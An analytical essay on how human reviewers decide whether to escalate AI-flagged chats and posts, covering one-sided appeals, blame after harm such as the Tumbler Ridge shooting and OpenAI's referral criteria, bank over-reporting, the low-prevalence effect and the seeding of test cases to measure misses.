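Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, used 4.1 million pitches to compare umpires' calls in 2026 with the trend from 2015 to 2025. They measured where the edge of the zone lay in practice and how sharply calls changed from strike to ball there, which roughly correspond to threshold and sensitivity. The edge moved inwards, towards the automated zone, by more than the earlier trend predicted, while the sharpness stayed on trend.

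On four-seam fastballs, the most common pitch, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of close pitches outside the zone, down from an average of 41.9% in earlier years. They called balls on 15.4% of close pitches inside the zone, almost unchanged from 15.3%. On changeups, wrong strikes fell from 40.8% to 20.2%, but wrong balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. Umpires had been getting more accurate for years, which probably kept wrong balls from rising on most other types of pitch.

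It is unclear how much of this the challenges caused. The league redefined the strike zone in the same season, and Lee and colleagues judge every year by the 2026 zone, so some of the earlier strikes they count as wrong were right under the rules of the time. The new system also applied to all umpires at once, so there was no comparison group.

After the system overturned a call, umpires tended to adjust their later calls in that game, but only at the edge of the strike zone where the mistake occurred. The adjustment was clear after a wrongly called ball but could be chance after a wrongly called strike. It was no longer detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, although small effects could have gone unnoticed. A single correction may wear off quickly. In tennis, the shift built up over months: once players could challenge calls, the share of close balls called in rose by about 0.6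 percentage points a month.

Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues (2026) studied the same baseball system in *Avoiding Being Caught*. According to Almog and colleagues, the study found that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within a game.

### One-sided checks on flags

Review teams often check escalations much more than dismissals, or the reverse. The two checks OpenAI describes, a second review stage and user appeals, cover only escalated chats, which gives reviewers a reason to dismiss flags.

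Other teams do the opposite. A compliance department worried about missed fraud might re-read closed cases but not escalated ones, which gives reviewers a reason to escalate. Similarly, David Almog suggests in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) that bail judges might release fewer defendants if an algorithm could overrule their decisions to release.

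The incentive can be strong. Suppose a second reader checks every escalation but only one dismissal in ten, and a reviewer cares only about not being overruled. If a flag has probability p of being real, escalating leads to a reversal with probability 1 − p, and dismissing leads to one with probability p/10. Escalating is safer only if p is above about 91%. If the second reader instead checked every dismissal and one escalation in ten, escalating would be safer whenever p was above about 9%. Real reviewers also want to get cases right, so their thresholds won't move this far, but the incentive pushes them in the same direction.

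Equal checking may not remove the pressure, because the consequences of a reversal matter as well as its likelihood. The tennis officials shifted towards the error that challenges exposed more often, apparently because being overruled on it was less unpleasant. In a review team, a wrong escalation might lead to a complaint and a meeting, while a second reader quietly reopens a wrong dismissal. A wrong dismissal can also be the worse one for the reviewer, especially when the case ends in harm and the public looks for someone to blame.

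### Appeals against decisions not to act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some protection against this imbalance. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, lets users of online platforms complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. People who reported content also have this right, which covers decisions "whether or not to remove" it. Someone who reports a threatening post can therefore challenge a reviewer's decision to leave it up.

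This works only if somebody outside the company knows about the decision. When a reviewer dismisses a model's flag on a post that nobody has reported, there is probably no one to complain. As platforms rely more on automated detection, more dismissals will be of this kind.

Even people who report posts may rarely get a decision changed. In the second half of 2025, the blogging platform Tumblr received 153 appeals from people who said they were contesting the outcome of a report, according to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*. Tumblr classed 144 as invalid, mostly because they did not concern an earlier report, rejected eight and approved one. Its reviewers therefore had almost no reason to expect that an appeal would overturn a dismissal. Meyer and Pershan (2022), who examined four large platforms before the Act applied, found ample room for improvement in how users could appeal, including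 when a platform took no action.

In baseball, the results of appeals depend on who makes them. Over the 2026 season, the automated system overturned 54% of 10,557 challenged calls, including 59% of catchers' challenges and 49% of batters', according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Players also ration their challenges. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a batter who accepted a wrongly called third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base. Most users can appeal without losing anything comparable, but many won't have time to appeal or won't know that they can.

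### Sampling both kinds of decision

A team can correct for one-sided appeals by drawing a random sample from both escalations and dismissals. The second reader should see the sampled items in a single queue, without the first reviewer's decisions, because a reader who knows those decisions may defer to them, as reviewers defer to a model's score.

The sampling rates can differ, as long as the team adjusts for them. If a lead re-reads one escalation in five and one dismissal in twenty, each wrong escalation found represents about five, and each wrong dismissal about twenty. Without this adjustment, the team would underestimate its misses fourfold compared with its false alarms.

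Reviewers can get lopsided feedback even when the lead samples their escalations and dismissals at the same rate. If the lead re-reads a tenth of each for reviewer A, A will hear about roughly 18 of the 180 false alarms and two of the 20 misses. Someone who reacts to each correction as the sports officials did will start to dismiss more. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, that would make A's decisions worse, because A's threshold is already right. The lead should therefore report how serious the errors are and explain whether the reviewer's threshold should move, and in which direction. Because the effect of a single correction seems to fade, regular summaries are probably better than occasional remarks about individual cases.

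Both kinds of correction should reach the reviewer in the same way, for example by private message with a chance to reply. The chance to reply matters more here than in tennis, where Hawk-Eye is almost always right. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply best where the checking system is very accurate. A second human reader may just disagree with the first, so a third should settle disputed cases before anyone counts them as errors.

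### Signs that the balance has tipped

A team judged only by appeals can look better while its decisions get worse. Suppose the only errors reviewers see are reversed escalations, and reviewer A's c rises from 0 to 0.3. AI recommendations produced a shift of about that size in Benk and Miller's experiment, though in the other direction. Reviewer A's false alarms would fall from 180 to about 114, leaving fewer grounds for appeal, so a lead who tracked only appeals would see an improvement. But misses would rise from 20 to about 29. If a miss does as much harm as 13 false alarms, total harm would rise from 440 to nearly 500 units.

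A change in reviewers' threshold should show up first in borderline flags. In tennis, the share of balls within 100 mm of the line that officials called "in" rose from 52.0% to 53.2%, while the adjusted share for balls within 20 mm rose by 6.2 points. As long as neither the model nor the rule has changed, a team could track how often reviewers escalate flags with middling scores. If that rate drifts, and the false alarm and miss rates in the random samples move in opposite directions, reviewers have probably changed their threshold.

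The lead can also look at what reviewers do after being overruled. If they escalate fewer borderline flags after a reversed escalation than after an upheld one, but barely change their decisions after a reversed dismissal, the checks are making them more likely to dismiss flags. This comparison needs many reversals, so it will work better for a whole team than for one person.

All of these signs require a baseline. Almog and colleagues could measure the shift only because Hawk-Eye had recorded matches before players could challenge calls. A team that plans a second look should first re-read a random sample of past escalations and dismissals. It could then introduce the check for half of its reviewers a few months before the rest, which would give it the comparison group that neither sport had.

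## Sharing out blame after harm: fear of misses and fear of false alarms

A team lead's corrections can change how readily reviewers escalate, but blame from outside the organisation can change it much more. Courts, ministers and journalists ask why nobody acted on a warning after a shooting or a large fraud, and they may ask why somebody did act on one after a wrongful arrest. If most of the blame falls on misses, reviewers have a reason to raise more false alarms, and vice versa.

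### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police. Some wanted to, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

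O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI decided that she had broken the rules and closed the account, but it did not tell the police because it had found no credible and imminent planning. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes the criterion for telling the police as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

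The case therefore met the threshold for a ban but not the higher one for a referral. The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, so its reviewers could not reconsider their decision based on what she wrote there.

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, according to the police. She then killed five students and a staff member at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. Some reports give nine deaths rather than eight because they include the shooter. Counts of the injured range from around two dozen, in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), to 27, in an April article by The Next Web (2026).

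Who made the decision is in dispute. Victims' families and people who were at the school have filed 37 lawsuits against OpenAI. The newest complaints allege that the company's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, and that the department in charge of public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that this is false. He said the investigators and the legal department both report to him, and the head of the department in charge of public relations had no part in the decision.

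OpenAI also decided not to report a teenager in Texas who, according to Mint, used ChatGPT to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates and uploaded a map of his school. As far as employees know, he has not committed any violence. His chats may have looked at least as alarming as those from British Columbia, but people tend to judge a decision by its outcome, and only the British Columbia decision became a scandal.

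### The new criterion and the number of referrals

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. O'Leary then wrote in a letter that the company had made its criterion more flexible, so that a case can now qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a means or a time. Under the new criterion, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April. The premier of British Columbia called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to Fortune (2026).

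OpenAI has not said exactly when the criterion changed and did not answer when Global News asked for a date. O'Leary wrote that work on it with outside experts had begun several months earlier. Some of the change may therefore have come before the shooting, in which case public blame can't explain all of it.

Referrals seem to have risen steeply. OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year before the change, according to Mint, and made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many. The two figures may not cover the same thing, because the earlier one comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and the later one from OpenAI. O'Leary also promised that the company would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems, so reviewers may now see more flags. But a rise this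 large probably also reflects a lower threshold for referral.

The lower threshold may well be right. Suppose OpenAI makes 770 more referrals a year and one of them prevents an attack. The extra referrals are worthwhile if the attack would have done more harm than the 769 needless ones, and many people would accept those if each meant a short, polite police visit.

Some referrals have far heavier consequences. OpenAI linked to a report on a farmer in Brazil as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. The police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet, according to Rijo. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but otherwise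 a man was held for 54 days because of a false alarm.

### How blame sets a personal threshold

Blame gives reviewers their own weighting of misses against false alarms, which can differ from the organisation's. A reviewer who cared only about blame would weigh each type of error by the blame it would bring multiplied by the chance that it comes to light.

For example, suppose that a discovered miss brings 100 times as much blame as a discovered false alarm, and that 2% of misses and 50% of false alarms are discovered. The expected blame for a miss is then 100 × 0.02 ÷ 0.5, or 4, times the expected blame for a false alarm, so a reviewer trying to minimize blame escalates only when the chance that the flag is real exceeds 20%. If a disaster elsewhere leads to lawsuits and hearings, and the expected blame for a miss grows tenfold, the ratio rises to 40 and the threshold falls to about 2.4%,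 although the harm that each error does to other people has not changed.

The shift would be smaller in practice, but the example shows how the same team can be too reluctant to escalate one year and too eager the next.

### Banks that report too much

Banks have faced one-sided blame for decades. They must monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the authorities, which use the reports to choose whom to investigate. Banks can be fined for failing to report money laundering. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2006) formally modeled this arrangement and concluded that excessive fines make banks report transactions that are less suspicious, which dilutes the information in the reports. He found the available evidence consistent with the model.

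If a report costs the bank one unit in staff time and the fine for a missed case is 50 units, the bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 2% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to 500 units, it saves money by reporting anything above 0.2%. These thresholds leave out the effects on the customer under suspicion and on the investigators who have to read the report, because the bank doesn't bear them.

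Even if the only goal is to catch criminals, over-reporting can be harmful because false referrals dilute the real ones. In the earlier example, reviewers A and B have the same sensitivity but different thresholds. From 1,000 flags, A escalates 260, of which 80 are real, and B escalates 400, of which 90 are real. If the police can properly investigate only 150 referrals and cannot rank them, they will find about 46 real cases among A's referrals and about 34 among B's. B misses fewer real cases than A, but the police catch fewer offenders from B's referrals. If they had time to investigate all 400, they would catch ten more with B.

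A chat company that lowers its referral threshold needs to know how many referrals the police can handle and whether they can pick out the urgent ones. Attaching a probability and the main reasons to each one would help the police rank the referrals.

Pressure to report does not always lower the quality of reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that had no inspection. Inspected banks reported more, especially when the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can look at how a bank finds suspicious transactions, whereas a bank fined for a missed case learns only that it should have reported one. That may be why inspections did not just produce more weak reports, though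 the study did not set out to compare inspections with fines.

### Overruling a machine that turns out to be right

Individuals face a similar risk when they overrule a model. Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with kept and deleted AI results, also led a 2025 study of mock jurors in the journal NEJM AI. In it, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether an AI had also read the scan, whether its result matched the radiologist's, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

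Study participants judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly when an AI had found it, and more leniently when the AI had missed it too. About 73% judged against the radiologist when the AI had found it, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something an AI has correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved.

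Every dismissed flag puts the reviewer in the harsher situation. The model marked every item in the queue, so whenever a dismissal ends in harm, there is a record that the model had flagged the item. In the Tumbler Ridge case, news coverage and lawsuits emphasized that OpenAI's system had flagged the account eight months earlier.

*If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* (AuntMinnie) reports that telling participants the AI's error rates softened their judgement. The relevant rate is the false discovery rate (the share of positive results that are wrong) when the AI flags an abnormality, and the false omission rate (the share of negative results that are wrong) when it doesn't. Someone who learns that most of an AI's warnings are false can understand why a careful person might dismiss one.

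If one of reviewer A's 20 misses ends in a death, a court will see only that flag. It would judge more fairly if it also knew that 900 of the 1,000 flags were harmless and that A correctly closed 720 of those 900. Few companies could produce such figures today, and OpenAI has published none for its flags on violence.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports a follow-up experiment with 282 participants that varied how the radiologist had worked. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The error was the same in both cases. A visible procedure can therefore protect the person who follows it even if it doesn't improve the decision, so organisations may be tempted to add steps that look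 careful. Both experiments used written scenarios, so the results may not hold for real jurors, who hear days of argument.

### Police who stopped making arrests

Police officers in Los Angeles came under the opposite pressure. In the late 1990s, around the time of the Rampart corruption scandal, their department began to investigate complaints from the public much more strictly. The economist Canice Prendergast studied the effects in *"Drive and Wave"* (2021), whose title refers to officers who drive through a neighbourhood and wave instead of getting out of the car. Arrests per crime fell by about 40% between 1998 and 2002, then rose again after the department relaxed its treatment of complaints in late 2002.

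Complaints mainly expose false alarms. Someone who is wrongly arrested knows the officer's name or can find it out, but a robbery victim usually doesn't know which patrol car drove past the robber an hour earlier. An officer who stops fewer people will attract fewer complaints. Similarly, a reviewer whose only feedback comes from appeals can improve their figures by dismissing more flags.

The recovery after 2002 makes it more likely that complaints caused the fall, since a general loss of morale after the scandal would not have ended just when the rules changed. But fewer arrests don't necessarily mean more misses. Some of the arrests that officers stopped making must have been unjustified, and reducing those was the purpose of the reform. Arrest counts alone can't show whether officers became more selective or simply did less. A review team that sees escalations drop after a wave of complaints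 won't be able to tell either, unless it re-reads some of the dismissed flags.

### Advice that provides cover

A model's recommendation can also move blame away from the person who follows it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), by the economist Alex Albright, compares Kentucky judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40%.

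A judge's most visible mistake is to release someone who then commits a violent crime, which corresponds to a miss. Needless detention rarely embarrasses a judge, because nobody can observe whether the detained person would have committed a crime if released. Albright's results are consistent with judges using the algorithm's recommendation to share the blame if a release goes wrong. The evidence for this motive is indirect, since judges may also have thought the recommendation was informative.

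The mock jurors give judges some reason to think this way. According to Penn State, they were less likely to find a radiologist liable for an error when the radiologist had agreed with the AI than when the two had disagreed. Protection from blame can counteract an excessive fear of one kind of error. It may have done so in Kentucky, where judges who feared blame for releases had a reason to detain too many people. A "low risk" label beside a flag could similarly reassure reviewers who are too afraid to dismiss any flags.

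A "low risk" label will make reviewers feel safer dismissing a flag even when the label is wrong, including reviewers who already dismiss too many. It also shifts part of the decision about the threshold for dismissing flags to whoever chose the score at which "low risk" begins, often an engineer who did not think of it as a decision about blame.

### The privacy case against more referrals

The Tumbler Ridge case led Canadian ministers to ask for more reports to the police, but there are serious objections. Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues for transparency from AI companies and consistent standards instead of a lower threshold for reporting. A broad duty to report could weaken privacy and extend corporate surveillance, because companies would have to search everyone's conversations for threats. People use chatbots to talk about anger, despair and violent fantasies that most of them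 will never act on. If they expect a police visit, some will stop, and the chatbot can no longer steer them towards help, though nobody has measured how many would stop.

Referrals can also hurt people directly. When OpenAI described its referral policy in 2025, critics quoted by Futurism worried that "swatters" could abuse it by making violent threats in someone else's name to get armed officers sent to that person's home. They also objected to sending armed police into mental health crises.

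Another objection is that the usual formula for the threshold assumes that escalating a real case always prevents the harm. If it does so only with probability q, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + qR), where a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm. If R is 35, the threshold is about 2.8% with perfect prevention. If police prevent only a quarter of the attacks they hear about, it rises to about 10%, because referring a real case does only a quarter as much good, while a needless referral does as much harm as before.

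Canadian police already knew the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Officers had been to the family's home several times over her mental health, and they had seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. A referral from OpenAI in June 2025 might therefore have changed nothing. It might equally have made a difference, because the police knew about the guns and the illness but not the chats, and OpenAI knew only about the chats. Weak evidence from a company can become strong when police combine it with their own records. This is a good argument for referring some cases on weaker evidence, provided that the police check their records before visiting anyone.

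Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that governments should require companies to report violent threats instead of leaving them to regulate themselves. US law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That figure is a poor guide to how many reports a similar law on threats would produce, because software can recognise known abuse images far more reliably than anyone can recognise a sincere threat. If companies were fined only for failing to report, Takáts's model predicts that they would send the police many reports that the police cannot use.

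### Protection for documented decisions

If fear of blame distorts reviewers' thresholds, an organisation could reduce that fear by promising not to penalise reviewers for decisions that turn out badly, as long as they followed the procedure and wrote down honest reasons at the time. The promise should cover both dismissals and escalations, because protecting only one gives reviewers a reason to prefer it.

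US federal law protects banks from customer lawsuits over the suspicious activity reports they file, but it gives no equivalent protection to a bank that looks into a transaction and wrongly decides not to report it. Many banks have therefore written long justifications for not reporting. In October 2025, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, and the federal banking regulators told banks in an FAQ that no rule requires them to document a decision not to file a report, and that a short statement will usually be enough if they choose to.

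The guidance removes a burden that fell on only one of the two choices. A rule that requires a note only from reviewers who overrule the model creates the same kind of burden. For flags about violence, dropping the notes altogether would be a mistake, because a reviewer without a record has no defence after harm and nobody can learn from the decision. Requiring an equally short note for both choices is better here too.

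No study here tests a promise of protection on people who review flags, so the support is indirect. Arrests in Los Angeles recovered when complaints became less threatening, and judges in Kentucky became more lenient when they had some protection from blame. Both cases suggest that people change their threshold for acting when they face less blame for one kind of error. Neither shows that decisions became more accurate, and a promise that is too generous could protect reviewers who write plausible notes without reading the chats. It should therefore exclude notes that the reviewer wrote or changed after learning the outcome, and decisions on conversations that the reviewer never opened, according to the log.

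### A record of both errors

An organisation can more easily justify protecting its reviewers if it can show how they decide across many cases. After a disaster, the public hears about one dismissed flag and almost nothing about the harmless chats that reviewers rightly closed, and after a wrongful arrest it hears only about the arrest. Publishing figures for both misses and false alarms would help people see either kind of case in proportion, as the AI's error rates did for the mock jurors.

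OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing referral counts by country. The report would be more useful if it included how many referrals the police considered worth pursuing, how many led to nothing, and how many dismissed flags a second reviewer would have referred. The police would need to tell the company the outcome of each referral, which is hard when an investigation is still open or the case is in another country. Even a rough rating, such as "useful", "not useful" or "unknown", would show whether a lower threshold was sending them too many useless referrals.

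Teams could also learn from re-reading old dismissals under a new criterion. *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Canada's AI minister said OpenAI would do this and pass on any cases that now qualify, but the company did not specifically confirm it to BetaKit. If a team re-read 500 old dismissals and found 40 that the new criterion would refer, it could check how many of those 40 users went on to do harm. Because violence is rare, the team will often find no known cases, so re-reading will measure the extra false alarms better than the misses the new criterion would prevent.

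### Who should choose the threshold

Reviewers are well placed to judge what a chat means and how likely the threat is to be real, but they have no special authority to decide how many needless police visits society should accept to prevent one attack. An organisation's leaders should make that choice in advance, write it down as a threshold for contacting the police, and answer for it. Reviewers are then accountable for reading the conversation carefully and giving an honest estimate, which is compared with the threshold to decide whether to contact the police.

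This division makes it easier to see what went wrong. If a reviewer gave a chat a 1% chance of leading to violence when a careful reader would have said 20%, the reviewer misread it. If the reviewer said 20% and the organisation's threshold was 50%, the fault lies with those who chose the threshold. O'Leary's letter points to the second explanation for Tumbler Ridge. If OpenAI would refer the same account under its new criterion, the chats contained enough to justify a referral, and the old criterion prevented it.

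Moving the decision up to leaders does not make it neutral, since they face lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. According to Mint, OpenAI staff from several departments went through about ten cases together in the summer of 2025 to settle the criterion for referrals. The investigators wanted many more referrals, and the legal team argued for users' privacy. Testing a rule on real cases is a good method, and including both sides guards against attending to only one kind of error. But someone has to settle the disagreement, and later readers should be able to find out who did and why.

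The same applies when a leader overrules the people who read the chats. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry that experts in the legal team make the judgement calls. Whoever makes that call should write a note, as the reviewer does, giving the estimate they accepted or rejected. Otherwise the organisation will have a record of its most junior staff's reasons but not of the reasons for the final decision.

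Some would take the choice away from companies. Canadian ministers and OpenAI reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. Outside experts would have less commercial interest in the decision, but they would need access to private conversations and could be just as afraid of missing the next attacker, so they too would need a stated threshold. Kwon said his staff know they may have to make a decision they will think about for the rest of their lives. A written threshold can't remove that burden, but with one, the person reading the chat does not also have to decide alone how much risk everyone else should bear.

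## Measuring each reviewer's false alarms and misses

Even when leaders set the threshold, they need to know which decisions were right to judge how well reviewers read conversations. Somebody usually investigates escalated flags, so the team learns about false alarms, but hardly anyone rechecks dismissed ones. A team that wants to measure misses has to search for them, and it often needs more cases than one reviewer can provide.

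### What ordinary records leave out

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, which arises when a person's decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records estimates the probability that a case is real among cases a person already thought were real, rather than among all cases.

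Managers can also misjudge a reviewer by looking only at the share of escalations that prove correct. If 80% do, the reviewer may have good judgement, or may escalate only the most obvious cases and dismiss the rest.

The useful measure of a reviewer's misses is the miss rate, which is the number of misses divided by the number of real cases. Raw accuracy and the share of dismissals that are wrong can both mislead. If 1% of flags are real, a reviewer who dismisses every flag is 99% accurate and only 1% of the dismissals are wrong, but the reviewer has missed every real case.

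False alarm rates are much easier to measure than miss rates. Suppose a reviewer escalates 600 of 10,000 flags, and investigators find that 60 were real and 540 harmless. The false alarm rate is 540 divided by the number of harmless flags in the queue. Nobody knows that number exactly, but the rate is about 5.5% whether the queue held 60 real cases or 160. The miss rate would be zero with 60 real cases and 63% with 160. When real cases are rare, a team can therefore estimate each reviewer's false alarm rate from ordinary records, as long as investigations settle whether each escalated flag was real.

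### What appeals and user reports can prove

Appeals and user reports can show the minimum number of errors, but not the total. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) explain why in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, which covers automated removals at platforms such as Meta, their employer. Each successful appeal is a removal that the platform itself reversed, so there are at least as many wrongful removals as successful appeals. Similarly, each post that the platform left up and then removed after a user's report counts as a miss.

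In their example, a platform removes a million posts, promises that no more than 3% of removals will be wrong, and reverses 47,000 on appeal. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The platform has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were made for other reasons, such as new evidence from the user. It doesn't need to wait for every appeal, since about 64% of these reversals would be enough to show the problem if all of them corrected mistakes. But it must match each reversal to the period in which it made the original decision. A low number of reversals doesn't show that the platform kept its promise, because most people may not have complained.

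The same arithmetic can show that one reviewer's false alarms exceed a limit, but it can't fairly rank two reviewers, because one may handle the kind of post whose authors usually appeal.

### Why people miss rare cases

People are more likely to miss a target when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues found that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when they cut the share of images containing the target from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

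Training does not remove the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in screeners who searched five sets of bags, with banned objects rare in all but the fourth. The screeners detected the objects better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the last one, according to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs.

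People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because they set a stricter threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people wanted much stronger evidence before reporting a rare target, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in the threshold, so the true average shift is probably smaller than the published one.

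Feedback after every decision made the shift larger. When almost every item is harmless, people mostly learn from this feedback that there was nothing to find, so they probably come to expect nothing. Summaries after a block of decisions had no reliable effect on the threshold, but all the evidence on them came from one publication. In some tasks where people sort borderline items without feedback, they shift the other way and count milder items as real once real ones become rare. A review team therefore has to measure its reviewers' misses and can't assume that they are too reluctant to escalate just because real cases are scarce.

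### Seeded cases

Seeded cases let a team measure misses directly, whereas reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how much they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw the work of AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often not the tests or outputs that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught a much larger share of the defects on some tasks than on others.

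Airports have the longest experience with seeding. Their X-ray systems project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real bags, record whether the screener reports them, and tell the screener immediately that the threat was a test. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener's odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in the projected-threat score.

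However, screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate projected images in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* and confirmed that some look artificial. A score of 90% on seeded cases therefore doesn't mean that a reviewer catches 90% of real ones. The scores also became less informative once the screeners' average passed 90%, because most people were near the top and the remaining differences were largely luck. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches that level.

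The airport's system did not measure false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid. A review team can measure them by seeding harmless items as well as real cases. It can take both from old flags with known answers, after changing names and other identifying details. If a reviewer escalates a seeded item, the system must stop it before anyone contacts the police or closes an account.

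Tests lose their value if people know when they are coming. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests that local airport staff ran on their own screeners. When an outside contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners at most of them did worse. Officials suspected the local tests had not stayed secret, partly because smaller airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap between the local and contractor results narrowed after officials discussed them with the airports.

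### How seeding changes reviewers' decisions

Seeding can also reduce misses, because it makes real cases seem more common. If 1% of flags are real and the team adds three seeded real cases for every 100 flags, reviewers meet about four times as many real-looking cases as before.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for rare letters among similar ones and added displays that always contained a target. In one experiment, detection of the letter that appeared in most of the added displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. In another, detection of a letter that never appeared in them did not benefit. Seeding a review queue with only threats of violence therefore probably won't make reviewers better at spotting fraud.

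False alarms did not rise in these experiments, but they were below 2% throughout, because an attentive person rarely mistakes one letter for another. Flags are more ambiguous than letters. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in earlier experiments by Wolfe's group, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both detection and false alarms.

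A larger field experiment found the same trade-off. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied 290 people who competed for prizes by identifying cancerous blood cells in images. Participants received feedback only on the third of the images that had known answers. Among the other images, 20% were cancerous. When 20% of the known-answer images were cancerous too, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. Raising the cancerous share of the known-answer images to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, which brought the two rates much closer together.

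None of these experiments involved flagged chats or posts, but they suggest that the share of real cases among the seeds affects reviewers' threshold, so the team should choose that share with the cost ratio in mind. The team should also keep the share steady. Otherwise, a change in scores may come from the new mix of seeds rather than from the reviewer.

### How many cases a personal score needs

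Scores based on a few seeded cases are very imprecise. If a reviewer misses two of 20, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 3% to 30%. With 20 misses in 200 cases, the interval narrows to about 7% to 15%. Even if the reviewer's false alarm rate were known to be 20%, two misses in 20 would fit a d′ anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.7.

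Comparing reviewers makes the problem worse. If 50 equally good reviewers each miss 10% of real cases and each see 20 seeds, about six of them will catch every seed and about two will miss at least a quarter by chance alone. A manager might then praise the six and retrain the two, even though all 50 are equally good.

Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of airport screeners' scores, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. On average, it took 125 seeded images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. It took 214 to reach 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for the person, and 481 to reach 0.9.

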